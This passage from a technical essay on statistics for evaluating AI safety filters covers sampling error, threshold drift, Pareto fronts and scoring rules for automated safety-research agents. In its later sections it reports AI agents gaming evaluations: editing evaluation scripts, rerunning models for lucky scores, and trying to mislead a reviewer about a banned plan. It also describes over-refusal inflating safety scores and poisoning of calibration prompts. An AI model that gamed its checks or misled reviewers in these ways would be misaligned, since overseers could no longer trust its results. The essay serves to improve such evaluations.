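The relative harm of different errors is usually uncertain, so it helps to report the range of weights over which each method is best. With one harmful request in 1,000, filter B is best if a successful attack is more than about 307 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Filter C is best between about 29 and 307 times, and below about 29 no filter is worth running. A company that can't say exactly how much worse an attack is may still know which range applies.

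## Sampling error and thresholds that drift

A tester measures every rate on a finite set of prompts, and another set of the same size would give slightly different rates. Matched comparisons are more sensitive to this sampling error than they appear, because an error in the matched metric also shifts the metric being compared.

### Error from both metrics

The *standard error* of a measured rate is the typical size of its chance error. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

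Suppose a tester sets the invented filter B to 5% over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts, runs 200 attacks and finds that 22% succeed. The standard error of the 22% is 2.9 percentage points. The 5% also has a standard error, 1.4 points, so the true over-refusal rate may be 3.6% or 6.4%. As over-refusal rises from 3% to 5%, the attack success rate against B falls from 33% to 22%, or 5.5 points per point of over-refusal. An error of 1.4 points in over-refusal therefore shifts the attack success rate by about 7.6 points.

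The two errors come from different prompts, so they are independent and their squares add:

SE² = a(1 − a)/n₁ + m² · r(1 − r)/n₂,

where a is attack success on n₁ attacks, r is over-refusal on n₂ harmless prompts and m is the slope of the curve. The total for B is about 8 points, as large as the gap between B and filter A at 5% over-refusal (22% against 30%). *Asymptotic properties of the sequential empirical ROC, PPV and NPV curves* (2012) gives the general theory, extending a 1996 result by Hsieh and Turnbull, and the error in its measured curve likewise has two independent parts.

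The slope matters only when the tester wants attack success at a given over-refusal rate. At a fixed threshold, each rate has its own interval, and the two combine easily into a rectangle because they are independent (*Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices*, 2021). *pROC*, a paper on software for these curves, gives both kinds of interval for a medical test. The interval for the test's detection rate is 26% to 54% at one fixed threshold and 33% to 69% at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%. The second interval is wider, although the two describe slightly different points on the curve.

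The slope is also an estimate. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) estimates it from the measured curve, using points a short distance to either side. This matters for filter B because its curve is flatter above 5%. Measured from 3% to 10%, the slope is 3, and the total error is about 5 points instead of 8. That is still too large to separate A from B, since A has its own error.

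Most of B's error comes from the harmless prompts, so adding more of them reduces it more than adding attacks. With the steeper slope, increasing the harmless prompts from 250 to 1,000 cuts the total error from 8.1 points to 4.8, while increasing the attacks from 200 to 800 cuts it only to 7.7.

On a steep curve, a few harmless prompts can change the result. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. On Llama-2, one detector caught 11.4% of a family of jailbreaks called SAA at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% of them at 7.6%. With 500 harmless prompts in the test, those rates differ by 11 false positives. On Llama-3, the same detector caught 0.2% of SAA attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues class that as a stable miss, unlike the Llama-2 result, which could easily have differed with another sample.

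### Shared prompts

If A and B were tested on separate prompts, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 12 points, so a gap of 8 could easily be due to chance. Testing both on the same prompts usually reduces the standard error, because some of the sampling error affects both equally. For example, a set of unusually alarming harmless prompts raises both over-refusal rates, so both filters get looser thresholds than they should.

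How much this helps depends on how often the filters agree. Suppose A lets through 60 of the 200 attacks and B lets through 44, with 40 getting past both. Only the 24 attacks on which they disagree (20 that got past only A and 4 that got past only B) affect the difference. The attack side then contributes 2.4 points of error, compared with 4.4 if each filter were tested on separate attacks.

| Harmless prompts that both filters wrongly block | Standard error of the 8-point gap |
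|---|---|
| Half of those that either one blocks | 8.5 points |
| All of them | 2.5 points |

The gap is less than one standard error in the first row. In the second it is more than three, which is strong evidence that B is better. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two filters' separate error bars. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* uses the same idea to assess an updated model. It starts from the old model's count of correct detections and adjusts it using only the cases on which the two models disagree.

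Resampling accounts for all of this without a formula. The tester draws 250 harmless prompts at random from the original 250, allowing repeats, and draws 200 attacks in the same way. The tester then resets both filters' thresholds to give 5% over-refusal on the drawn harmless prompts, and records the gap in attack success on the drawn attacks. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps gives a 95% confidence interval. Each round must use the same drawn prompts for both filters. It must also reset the thresholds, or the interval will leave out the error in over-refusal.

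*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) did the first of these but not the second. In each of 5,000 rounds, it drew a sample of cases and compared both monitors on it. On one benchmark, adding a model's internal activations to a text-based monitor raised detection by 26 points at a 5% false-alarm budget, with an interval from 15 to 43. At a 10% budget the gain was 8 points, with an interval from −2 to 22. The thresholds were fixed throughout, so these intervals describe the two monitors only at those thresholds. A different calibration set would have given different thresholds and perhaps a different gain.

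### Low false-positive rates need many harmless prompts

A threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends only on the highest-scoring harmless examples. BioFirewall uses 362 harmless examples, so only about four of them determine the threshold, and Mahaboob Ali and colleagues give an interval of 43% to 89% for their classifier's 72% detection rate. Resampling can't fully fix this, because it only repeats the few high-scoring examples already in the set.

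The sampling error in a measured false positive rate, as a fraction of that rate, is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of false positives. With four false positives, the error is about half the rate, and with 100 it is about a tenth. To get 100, a tester needs about 2,000 harmless prompts at a 5% rate, 10,000 at 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%.

A less demanding aim is to be fairly sure that the true rate is below the budget. The strictest usable rule sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. If more than a share b of all harmless cases scored above that threshold, the chance that none of the m did would be less than (1 − b)^m. Requiring this chance to be at most 5% gives

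m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − b).

Gao calculates that this takes 29 cases for a 10% budget and 59 for a 5% budget. The same formula gives 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

A calibration set can meet the minimum size and still give a stricter threshold than the budget requires. One of Gao's calibration sets had 69 harmless cases, so the threshold for a 5% budget was the highest score among them. On the test cases, the combined monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% and detected 64% of what it should have. A larger calibration set would have supported a looser threshold within the same budget. Another set had 23 cases, too few even for a 10% budget. In that situation Gao's procedure sets no finite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention instead of a false-alarm rate of zero.

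These counts are for independent cases. A hundred rewordings of one harmless request are closer to one case than to a hundred, and the same is true of a hundred attempts at one task. With repeated attempts, the false-alarm rate also depends on whether a case is a single attempt or the whole task. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of tasks with ten independent attempts.

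### Lucky points on a Pareto front

Choosing the best of many measured results selects for luck as well as quality. If 150 methods are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 2.6 standard errors better than the true value. With a true attack success rate of 22% and 200 attacks per method, the winner's measured rate would be about 14%. The bias is smaller if all the methods face the same attacks, because an easy set lowers the measured rate for all of them.

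Random seeds can have the same effect. Tehabsim and colleagues reran a published jailbreak detector with about 50 seeds on each of four models. They ranked the seeds by the detector's average ability to rank attacks above harmless prompts, and the published seed came first on three models and second on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about how the detector's developers chose the seeds. A rerun with a new seed is still likely to give a somewhat worse result.

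An observed Pareto front has this problem on both metrics, because a measurement that is low by chance on either one can keep a point on the front. Suppose a tester measures one filter at one setting ten times, with fresh prompts each time, but mistakes the results for ten different settings. The true values are 5% over-refusal and 22% attack success. By chance, some measurements will be low on one metric and some on the other. On average, the lowest over-refusal rate will be about 2.9%, the lowest attack success rate will be about 17.5%, and about three of the ten points will be undominated. When plotted, the undominated points look like a short trade-off curve that is closer to the ideal corner than the filter's true values are.

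One remedy is to choose the front on one set of data and measure it again on another, but some of the chosen points may then dominate others. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) shows why a tester shouldn't simply drop the newly dominated points. A user with only the first set of data could have picked one of them. Dropping them also rewards a search program for returning as many points as possible, to be selected using the test data.

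Feurer and colleagues instead calculate two fronts from the test results. The *optimistic* front contains the chosen points that no other chosen point dominates, and the *pessimistic* front contains those that don't dominate any other. The difference between their hypervolumes is the *approximation gap*. The gap is zero if no chosen point dominates another on the new data.

The experiment used a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with 200 for choosing settings and 200 for the final test. The two metrics were precision and recall (the share of positive cases found). Random search tried up to 500 settings for each of two kinds of model.

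| Model | Settings tried | Hypervolume when chosen | Test, pessimistic | Test, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 |
| Random forest | 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 |
| Linear model | 200 | 0.633 | 0.586 | 0.599 |
| Linear model | 500 | 0.634 | 0.564 | 0.592 |

Extending the search from 200 settings to 500 seemed to improve the random forest, but its pessimistic hypervolume fell. After 200 settings, even its pessimistic value beat the linear model's optimistic one, but after 500 the ranges overlapped, and Feurer and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which model is better. This is one small dataset, which they picked partly because its results vary a lot. The method also treats the test results as exact, although with 200 test cases they contain plenty of error too.

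A budget, such as a 5% cap on over-refusal, creates a similar bias. Among the settings that appear to meet the cap, the one with the lowest attack success often actually exceeds it. A filter with a true over-refusal rate of 5.5% will pass the cap on 250 prompts more than a third of the time. Feurer and colleagues cite work from 2016 that measured the chosen setting again and gave it the worst possible score if it broke the constraint. This is harsh on settings that barely exceed the cap, but it stops a search from benefiting from them.

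### Attainment functions

Results vary by chance with the training run as well as the prompts, because each run of a method has its own trade-off curve. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, one detector on the model Mistral caught anywhere from none to all of the SAA attacks, depending on the seed.

*On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers* (Fonseca and Fleming, 1996) describes how to summarise such curves without averaging their points. A run *attains* a pair of values if at least one of its points equals or dominates that pair. The *attainment function* gives the probability that a run attains a given pair, which the tester estimates as the share of runs that do.

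Here are invented results for five training runs of one method. Each entry is the lowest attack success rate that the run reaches within the over-refusal budget.

| Run | 3% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 22% | 12% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 13% |
| 3 | 30% | 24% | 17% |
| 4 | 41% | 23% | 11% |
| 5 | 34% | 26% | 14% |
| Median | 34% | 24% | 13% |

Three of the five runs attain 5% over-refusal with 25% attack success, so the estimated attainment for that pair is 0.6. The bottom row lies on the *50% attainment surface*, the boundary of the pairs that at least half of the runs attain. The 25% and 75% surfaces show the spread around it, as a box plot does for a single metric.

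The median row doesn't describe a typical run, since only run 1 does at least as well as the median at all three budgets. Fonseca and Fleming call this the main limitation of their method, because it treats each pair of values separately. Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca (2011), in *The Relationship Between the Covered Fraction, Completeness and Hypervolume Indicators*, describe higher-order attainment functions, which give the probability that one run attains several pairs at once. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has used versions beyond the second order in practice, because the computation is too difficult.

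They also prove that the average hypervolume over many runs equals the integral of the attainment function over the region bounded by the reference point. Unlike that average, the attainment function shows where on the curve the runs did well and doesn't change when an axis is made logarithmic.

Fonseca and Fleming compared two versions of a search algorithm on an engineering problem, running each 21 times. One version had an added component that spreads out its solutions. They tested point by point along the combined median surface and found, at 95% confidence, that this version did better at the two ends of the trade-off and worse in the middle. At 99% confidence, the disadvantage in the middle was no longer significant. They warn that running many tests along one surface raises the chance of a false finding, and that neighbouring tests are not independent. Most safety papers report fewer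 than five runs, and even five would be too few for tests like these.

### Thresholds that drift

More prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't correct for differences between the calibration prompts and the ones the filter will receive. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. With 200 prompts, chance alone could raise the rate to about 9%, but one detector's rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. On Llama-2, average detection across twelve families of jailbreaks then fell from 97% to 57%, which means that much of the earlier performance came from running at a false-positive rate above the declared 5%.

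Gao makes a similar check on AI agents that read malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. A threshold that should have kept the false alarm rate below 10% gave 14 false alarms in 75 test cases, or 18.7%. The population had almost certainly changed between calibration and testing, because a result that high would have had a probability of about 0.2% if both sets of cases had come from the same population.

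A threshold can drift even on the same prompts if the underlying model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026), Shire and Kim measured this for *probes*, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. They trained each probe on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probe or its threshold.

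Shire and Kim studied 16 updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters and tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. To separate drift from sampling error, they randomly split the harmless prompts between calibration and testing 1,000 times and averaged the results. They say a probe *fails closed* if its false-positive rate at least doubles and *fails open* if the rate falls to half or less.

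Ten of the 18 cases failed closed and one failed open. Four of the ten are borderline, because the range of their results over the 1,000 divisions includes increases smaller than twofold. The table shows the largest change in each direction and one of the seven cases that stayed within the limits. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
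|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model to chat model | 1.6 | 37% to 43% | 0.909 to 0.913 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple of 17.4 is the average of the ratios from each division, so it differs from the ratio of those two averages.) AUROC barely moved in any of the 18 cases, so a check based on it would have passed them all. AUROC measures only the order of the scores, which stays the same if an update raises every score by the same amount, even as many more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

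Eight of the nine cases in the study's first phase failed closed, and two of nine did in the second. The first phase mostly replaced base models with chat models, and the second mostly replaced one chat model with another. The phases also presented the prompts in different formats, so the difference suggests, but doesn't show, that routine updates are safer. Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

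Recalibration took little work and no new labels. It involved running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and setting a new 1% threshold on their scores. In all nine first-phase cases, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single recalibration would be less exact than that average, since 1,000 prompts leave a standard error of 0.3 percentage points on a rate of 1%.

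Recalibration did not always restore detection to its earlier level. For the update in the first row, the probe recalibrated to its original false-positive rate flagged 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. The apparent jump to 79% had come entirely from the looser operating point. In most of the other first-phase cases, detection after recalibration was close to its earlier level or above it.

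The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. A 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts depends on the ten highest scores, so an attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set can push the threshold above every harmless prompt's score. When Shire and Kim tried this, the recalibrated probes flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

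## Scoring AI agents that search for safety methods

AI agents have begun to invent safety methods. A developer gives them a score to raise, and they propose a method, train a model with it, read the result and try again, often hundreds of times. A flaw in the scoring rule does more damage in this kind of search than in an ordinary comparison. Suppose one method in fifty scores well only because of a loophole in the rule. A tester who compares three methods has a 6% chance of including at least one such method, while an agent that tries 150 has a 95% chance. The agent keeps whatever scored best, and if several agents share their code, the others build on it.

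Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that searched for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Their score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovered. They reached 0.97, while two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of work. But one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. On a coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against some tests and read off the result. Anthropic disqualified these entries. The best remaining method also worked on new maths and coding tasks, but it gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. In the full report, Anthropic concludes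 that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations.

Loose rules make gaming more likely. In the pilot study of *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent received the original code and data of published scientific benchmarks and tried to improve the reported metric. It gamed the evaluation severely on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by testing only on a favourable part of the test set or by editing the evaluation script. According to the paper, this need not involve malicious intent, because many of the codebases have no fixed data splits or clear metric definitions.

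### Ten alignment failures and one score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the most detailed test so far of agents that search for safety methods. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten known failures of language models, taking one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, wrote up a method before seeing any results, and used it to train an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program tested the trained model and posted its score and the code where all five agents could see them. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a monitoring model read their code before it ran.

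Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the share of the safety gap closed is

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before the new training and 1 is a perfect score. Both ends of this scale are fixed in advance, so a method's score doesn't depend on what the other agents submit. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

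The geometric mean penalises uneven gains. The winning method for sycophancy closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its overall score was 26.4%, so it must have closed about 8% on the third. An arithmetic mean would have given 36%.

The study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports for each failure the best score among the methods that passed a check on general ability.

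| Failure | What the model does wrong | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
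| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

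Several tests checked whether the gains were real. For each failure, the agents never saw one of the benchmarks, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark in all ten cases. From the leading methods for each failure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner then picked the one with the best score on the unseen benchmark and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool that had played no part in the selection. In a Petri audit, one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

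In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt closed 65% of the gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

Using several benchmarks was important. When a team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that measured the same failure, the method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed only 2.0% of it on the other.

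Small differences near the top of the leaderboard seem to mean little. For two of the failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited four methods from different parts of the ranking. On deception, where a lower rating is safer, the untrained model was rated 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, most of the improvement in the audit came in the lower half of the ranking, but four methods per failure are too few to show whether the gains level off.

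### The capability check as a comparison rule

A method was eligible to win only if its model passed the capability check. The evaluator tested each model on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school maths problems from a benchmark called GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the original model's interval. This happens only when

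p₀ − p₁ > 1.96·(SE₀ + SE₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the accuracies before and after training and SE₀ and SE₁ are their standard errors.

Requiring the two intervals to separate is lenient, because an ordinary significance test for the difference between two accuracies replaces SE₀ + SE₁ with the smaller √(SE₀² + SE₁²). A paired test, which counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, can detect even smaller drops. The table shows how far accuracy must fall from about 60% for each test to detect the drop. The paired-test figures assume that 20% of the questions are ones that only one model gets right.

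| Test questions | Intervals must separate | Ordinary test | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 points | 10 points | 6 points |
| 300 | 11 points | 8 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 4 points | 3 points |

With 200 questions, a paired test would therefore detect about as small a drop as the study's rule does with 1,000.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the margin in their own tests at roughly 11 to 13 points and write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". The winning methods used much of this margin. IFEval accuracy fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 10 points for the reward-hacking winner. But MMLU accuracy stayed level or rose for eight of the ten.

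None of these drops is large enough to fail the check by itself, but together they are good evidence of a real loss. If training had no effect on IFEval and the runs were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,024. The true chance is somewhat higher because the ten runs used only five base models and the same 200 prompts, so their errors are related. The study's first version described general capability as preserved, and the later version describes it as "largely" preserved. Anthropic still writes in its public summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than the results support.

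Any loss within the margin has no effect on a method's score, so the methods that pass are not matched on capability. Suppose one method closes 60% of the safety gap and loses 12 points on IFEval, while another closes 55% and loses nothing. Both pass, but the first scores higher. An agent that keeps the highest-scoring method will tend to select methods with losses close to the margin whenever safety and capability conflict, even if it isn't trying to exploit the check.

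The rule also becomes more lenient as the test gets smaller. A better check would declare a margin, such as 5 points, and pass a method only if its confidence interval rules out a larger loss. Smaller tests would then be harder to pass. With 1,000 questions and the same 20% rate of disagreement, a method that does no damage would pass at least about 95% of the time. With 200 questions it would fail about half the time, so the check needs the larger test.

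### Human ideas that scored zero

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The capability check affected the two sides differently. Human ideas that failed it scored zero, including three with substantial safety scores.

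| Failure | Best human idea that passed | Best human idea that failed | Agents' best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51% | 68% | 82% |
| Power seeking | none | 23% | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 2% | 15% | 79% |

An agent whose method failed the check could lower the learning rate, train on less data or add a term that protects general ability, and then try again. The human researchers submitted each idea once and could not retune it. A weaker version of the 68% idea might have passed and still closed more than 51% of the gap, but the study doesn't report weaker versions of the ideas that failed. One human proposal for deception included a way to weaken the method, by mixing the trained weights back towards the original ones if the capability tests went badly.

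Counting the failed ideas at their full safety scores wouldn't change which side won, but it would shrink the lead on deception from 31 points to 14. Anthropic writes that the agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal. That fits scores of 82% and 68%, so the comparison appears to count the idea that failed. The same summary also compares the agents' average of 85% over several runs with an average of 20% for the six human ideas. The agents' average includes only the best of many attempts from each run, whereas the human average includes the weakest ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat the human results as a direct comparison.

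### Joint runs with a limit on over-refusal

In the main runs, agents worked on one failure at a time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had twelve agents improve ten kinds of behaviour at once, for a week on each of two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each attempt went through a Petri audit of 548 conversations. The evaluator checked capability and also rejected models that produced gibberish, showed more signs of detecting that they were being tested, became significantly worse on any of the ten behaviours, or refused more harmless requests.

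The over-refusal limit had the largest effect. A judge rated each conversation from 1 (no unjustified refusal) to 10 (refusal of a plainly harmless request). The evaluator rejected a model if the confidence interval for its average rating lay entirely above the untrained model's.

| Model | Attempt | Safety score | Over-refusal rating (95% interval) | Limit for the lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
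| GLM-4-32B | Winner | 21.6 | 1.047 (1.024 to 1.071) | 1.024 |
| GLM-4-32B | Highest score, rejected | 48.0 | 1.871 (1.719 to 2.028) | 1.024 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Winner | 38.7 | 1.015 (1.004 to 1.030) | 1.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Highest score rejected for over-refusal alone | 42.8 | 1.034 (1.011 to 1.061) | 1.005 |

On GLM-4-32B, 69 of the 73 rejections were at least partly for over-refusal, and every attempt that scored between 21.6 and 48.0 exceeded the over-refusal limit. Without that limit, the search would have chosen a model that was safer mainly because it refused more. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, the methods rejected for over-refusal also scored higher. They closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark, compared with 28.6% for those that passed, and one of the rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

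Both winners in the joint runs are at the limit. On Qwen2.5-72B, the intervals for the winner and the rejected attempt overlap over most of the winner's range, so the data hardly separate them on over-refusal. A difference of 0.007 at the lower end of the interval decided which one won. Both winners also refused slightly more than the untrained models, whose ratings were 1.011 and 1.002. These increases are small, but the judge rated the same adversarial conversations used to measure safety, which may contain few harmless requests. A separate set of harmless prompts would be a better test of over-refusal.

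The safety score in the joint runs has a flaw of its own. Requiring all ten behaviours to improve would have given too many methods a score of zero, so the formula takes the geometric mean over only the behaviours that improved and multiplies it by the share that did:

score = (k/10) · (c₁·c₂·…·cₖ)^(1/k),

where k is the number of behaviours that improved and each c is the share of the gap closed. Under this formula, a small improvement can lower the score. The GLM-4-32B winner closed 9.4% of the gap on "harmful uplift", which means giving help that makes serious harm easier. If it had closed only 5%, with everything else unchanged, its score would have been 20.3. With no improvement at all on harmful uplift, it would have been 21.4. A method can therefore dominate another and still score lower, which gives an agent a reason to leave its weakest behaviour alone. Nothing in the study suggests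 that the agents noticed this. Adding a small constant to every share before taking the mean over all ten would remove the problem.

### Lucky re-runs

After the main runs, a monitoring model searched the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. They flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent reran the same model hoping for a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, and none became a reported winner.

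An agent can raise its score without a new idea by re-running the same method and reporting the best result. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs will on average be 4.6 points above the model's true average. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists this among the known exploits, because an evaluator that accepts scores from single runs lets an agent search over random seeds without penalty. It also describes agents that submitted both possible labels for a hidden test item and compared the two scores to find out which label was right.

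Banning re-runs doesn't remove the luck, because testing 150 slight variations on one method gives almost as many chances of a lucky score as running the same method 150 times. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that each of their main results is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and is therefore too high. The human ideas didn't have this advantage. The Petri results don't share this bias, because nobody used them to select a method.

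A better remedy is to keep agents from benefiting from lucky scores. The evaluator can return the saved score when an agent resubmits the same weights, train the leading methods with several new seeds, and base the final ranking on fresh test prompts. Retraining the top ten methods with three seeds each would add 30 training runs to a search of 150. These measures also work against cheating that a monitor would miss. Anthropic notes that its monitor benefits from Opus 4.8's tendency to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, a tendency that future models may not share.

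### Scores based on more than one operating point

A pass/fail check scores each method at one operating point and doesn't count differences on the guardrail metric within the limit. At least three alternatives give agents credit for a better trade-off.

The first is to score every method at several declared budgets, such as losses of 2, 5 and 10 points on IFEval, and average the results. A method that is too strong for the 2-point budget could still earn credit at 10 points, and its developer could offer a weaker version for the smaller budgets. Agents would probably use up each budget, as the winners of the joint runs did, but the methods would then be roughly matched at each level. Agents could also neglect everything between the declared levels, or retrain until a damaging method happened to get a good capability score. The tests would also need to be larger. With 200 prompts and 20%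 disagreement, the standard error of a measured loss is about 3 points, which is too large to tell a 2-point loss from a 5-point one. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 2,000 prompts.

Another approach is to keep a shared Pareto front and score each submission by the hypervolume it adds. *MOAE* (2026), a method for improving AI agents without retraining them, searches in a similar way, keeping candidates with different trade-offs instead of reducing them to one score. Scoring by added hypervolume gives agents a reason to explore neglected parts of the curve, and a copy of an existing method scores zero. But the score depends on the order of submission. With the reference point at 25% over-refusal and 60% attack success, the invented filter C scores 805 if it comes first and 36 if filter B is already on the front.

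An agent could also increase hypervolume by filling gaps with minor variations. If the front contains only filter B's five settings, adding a threshold with 4% over-refusal and 27.5% attack success adds 5.5 square points without any new method. Re-runs that score well by chance are a more serious problem, because their points stay on the front. Re-measuring the whole front would remove most of these points, and rewarding only gains larger than the measurement error would discourage gap-filling.

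The most informative option is to require a sweep, in which every method must come with a dial and the evaluator tests it at five settings, then scores the resulting curve between two declared budgets. An agent could exploit this by submitting a dial that switches between five unrelated models, each tuned for one setting. If the evaluator chooses the settings after submission, the dial has to work throughout its range. An agent might still stretch the dial so that most of its range lies where the method does best, so the evaluator should choose settings by the guardrail values they produce.

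The compute time required differs a good deal. The table assumes 150 methods, with half an hour to train each model and half an hour to test it.

| Scoring rule | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| One setting with a pass/fail check | 150 |
| Hypervolume added to a shared front, with ten points measured again | 155 |
| Three budgets, mixing weights to reach each one | 300 |
| Three budgets, training a model for each one | 450 |
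| Five-point sweep with a dial that needs no retraining | 450 |
| Five-point sweep with a training run for each setting | 750 |

The rows for three budgets don't include the compute needed to find settings that meet each budget, and larger capability tests would increase the compute in every row. With a fixed total of 150 chip-hours, a five-point sweep with retraining can cover only 30 methods instead of 150.

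Each of the 340 attempts that the evaluator scored on GLM-4-32B already has both a safety score and an over-refusal rating. Publishing all the pairs would show the best safety score the search found at any over-refusal limit, without any new evaluations. The pairs come from different methods, so they would not show the trade-off curve of any one method.

A search can also screen all 150 methods at one setting and then sweep only the best ten. Testing those ten at four more settings each brings the total to 190 chip-hours, about a quarter more than the pass/fail check alone. The developer then has to choose the screening setting carefully, because screening at 10% over-refusal would eliminate filter C first, although it is the best of the three invented filters at 1% and 3%.
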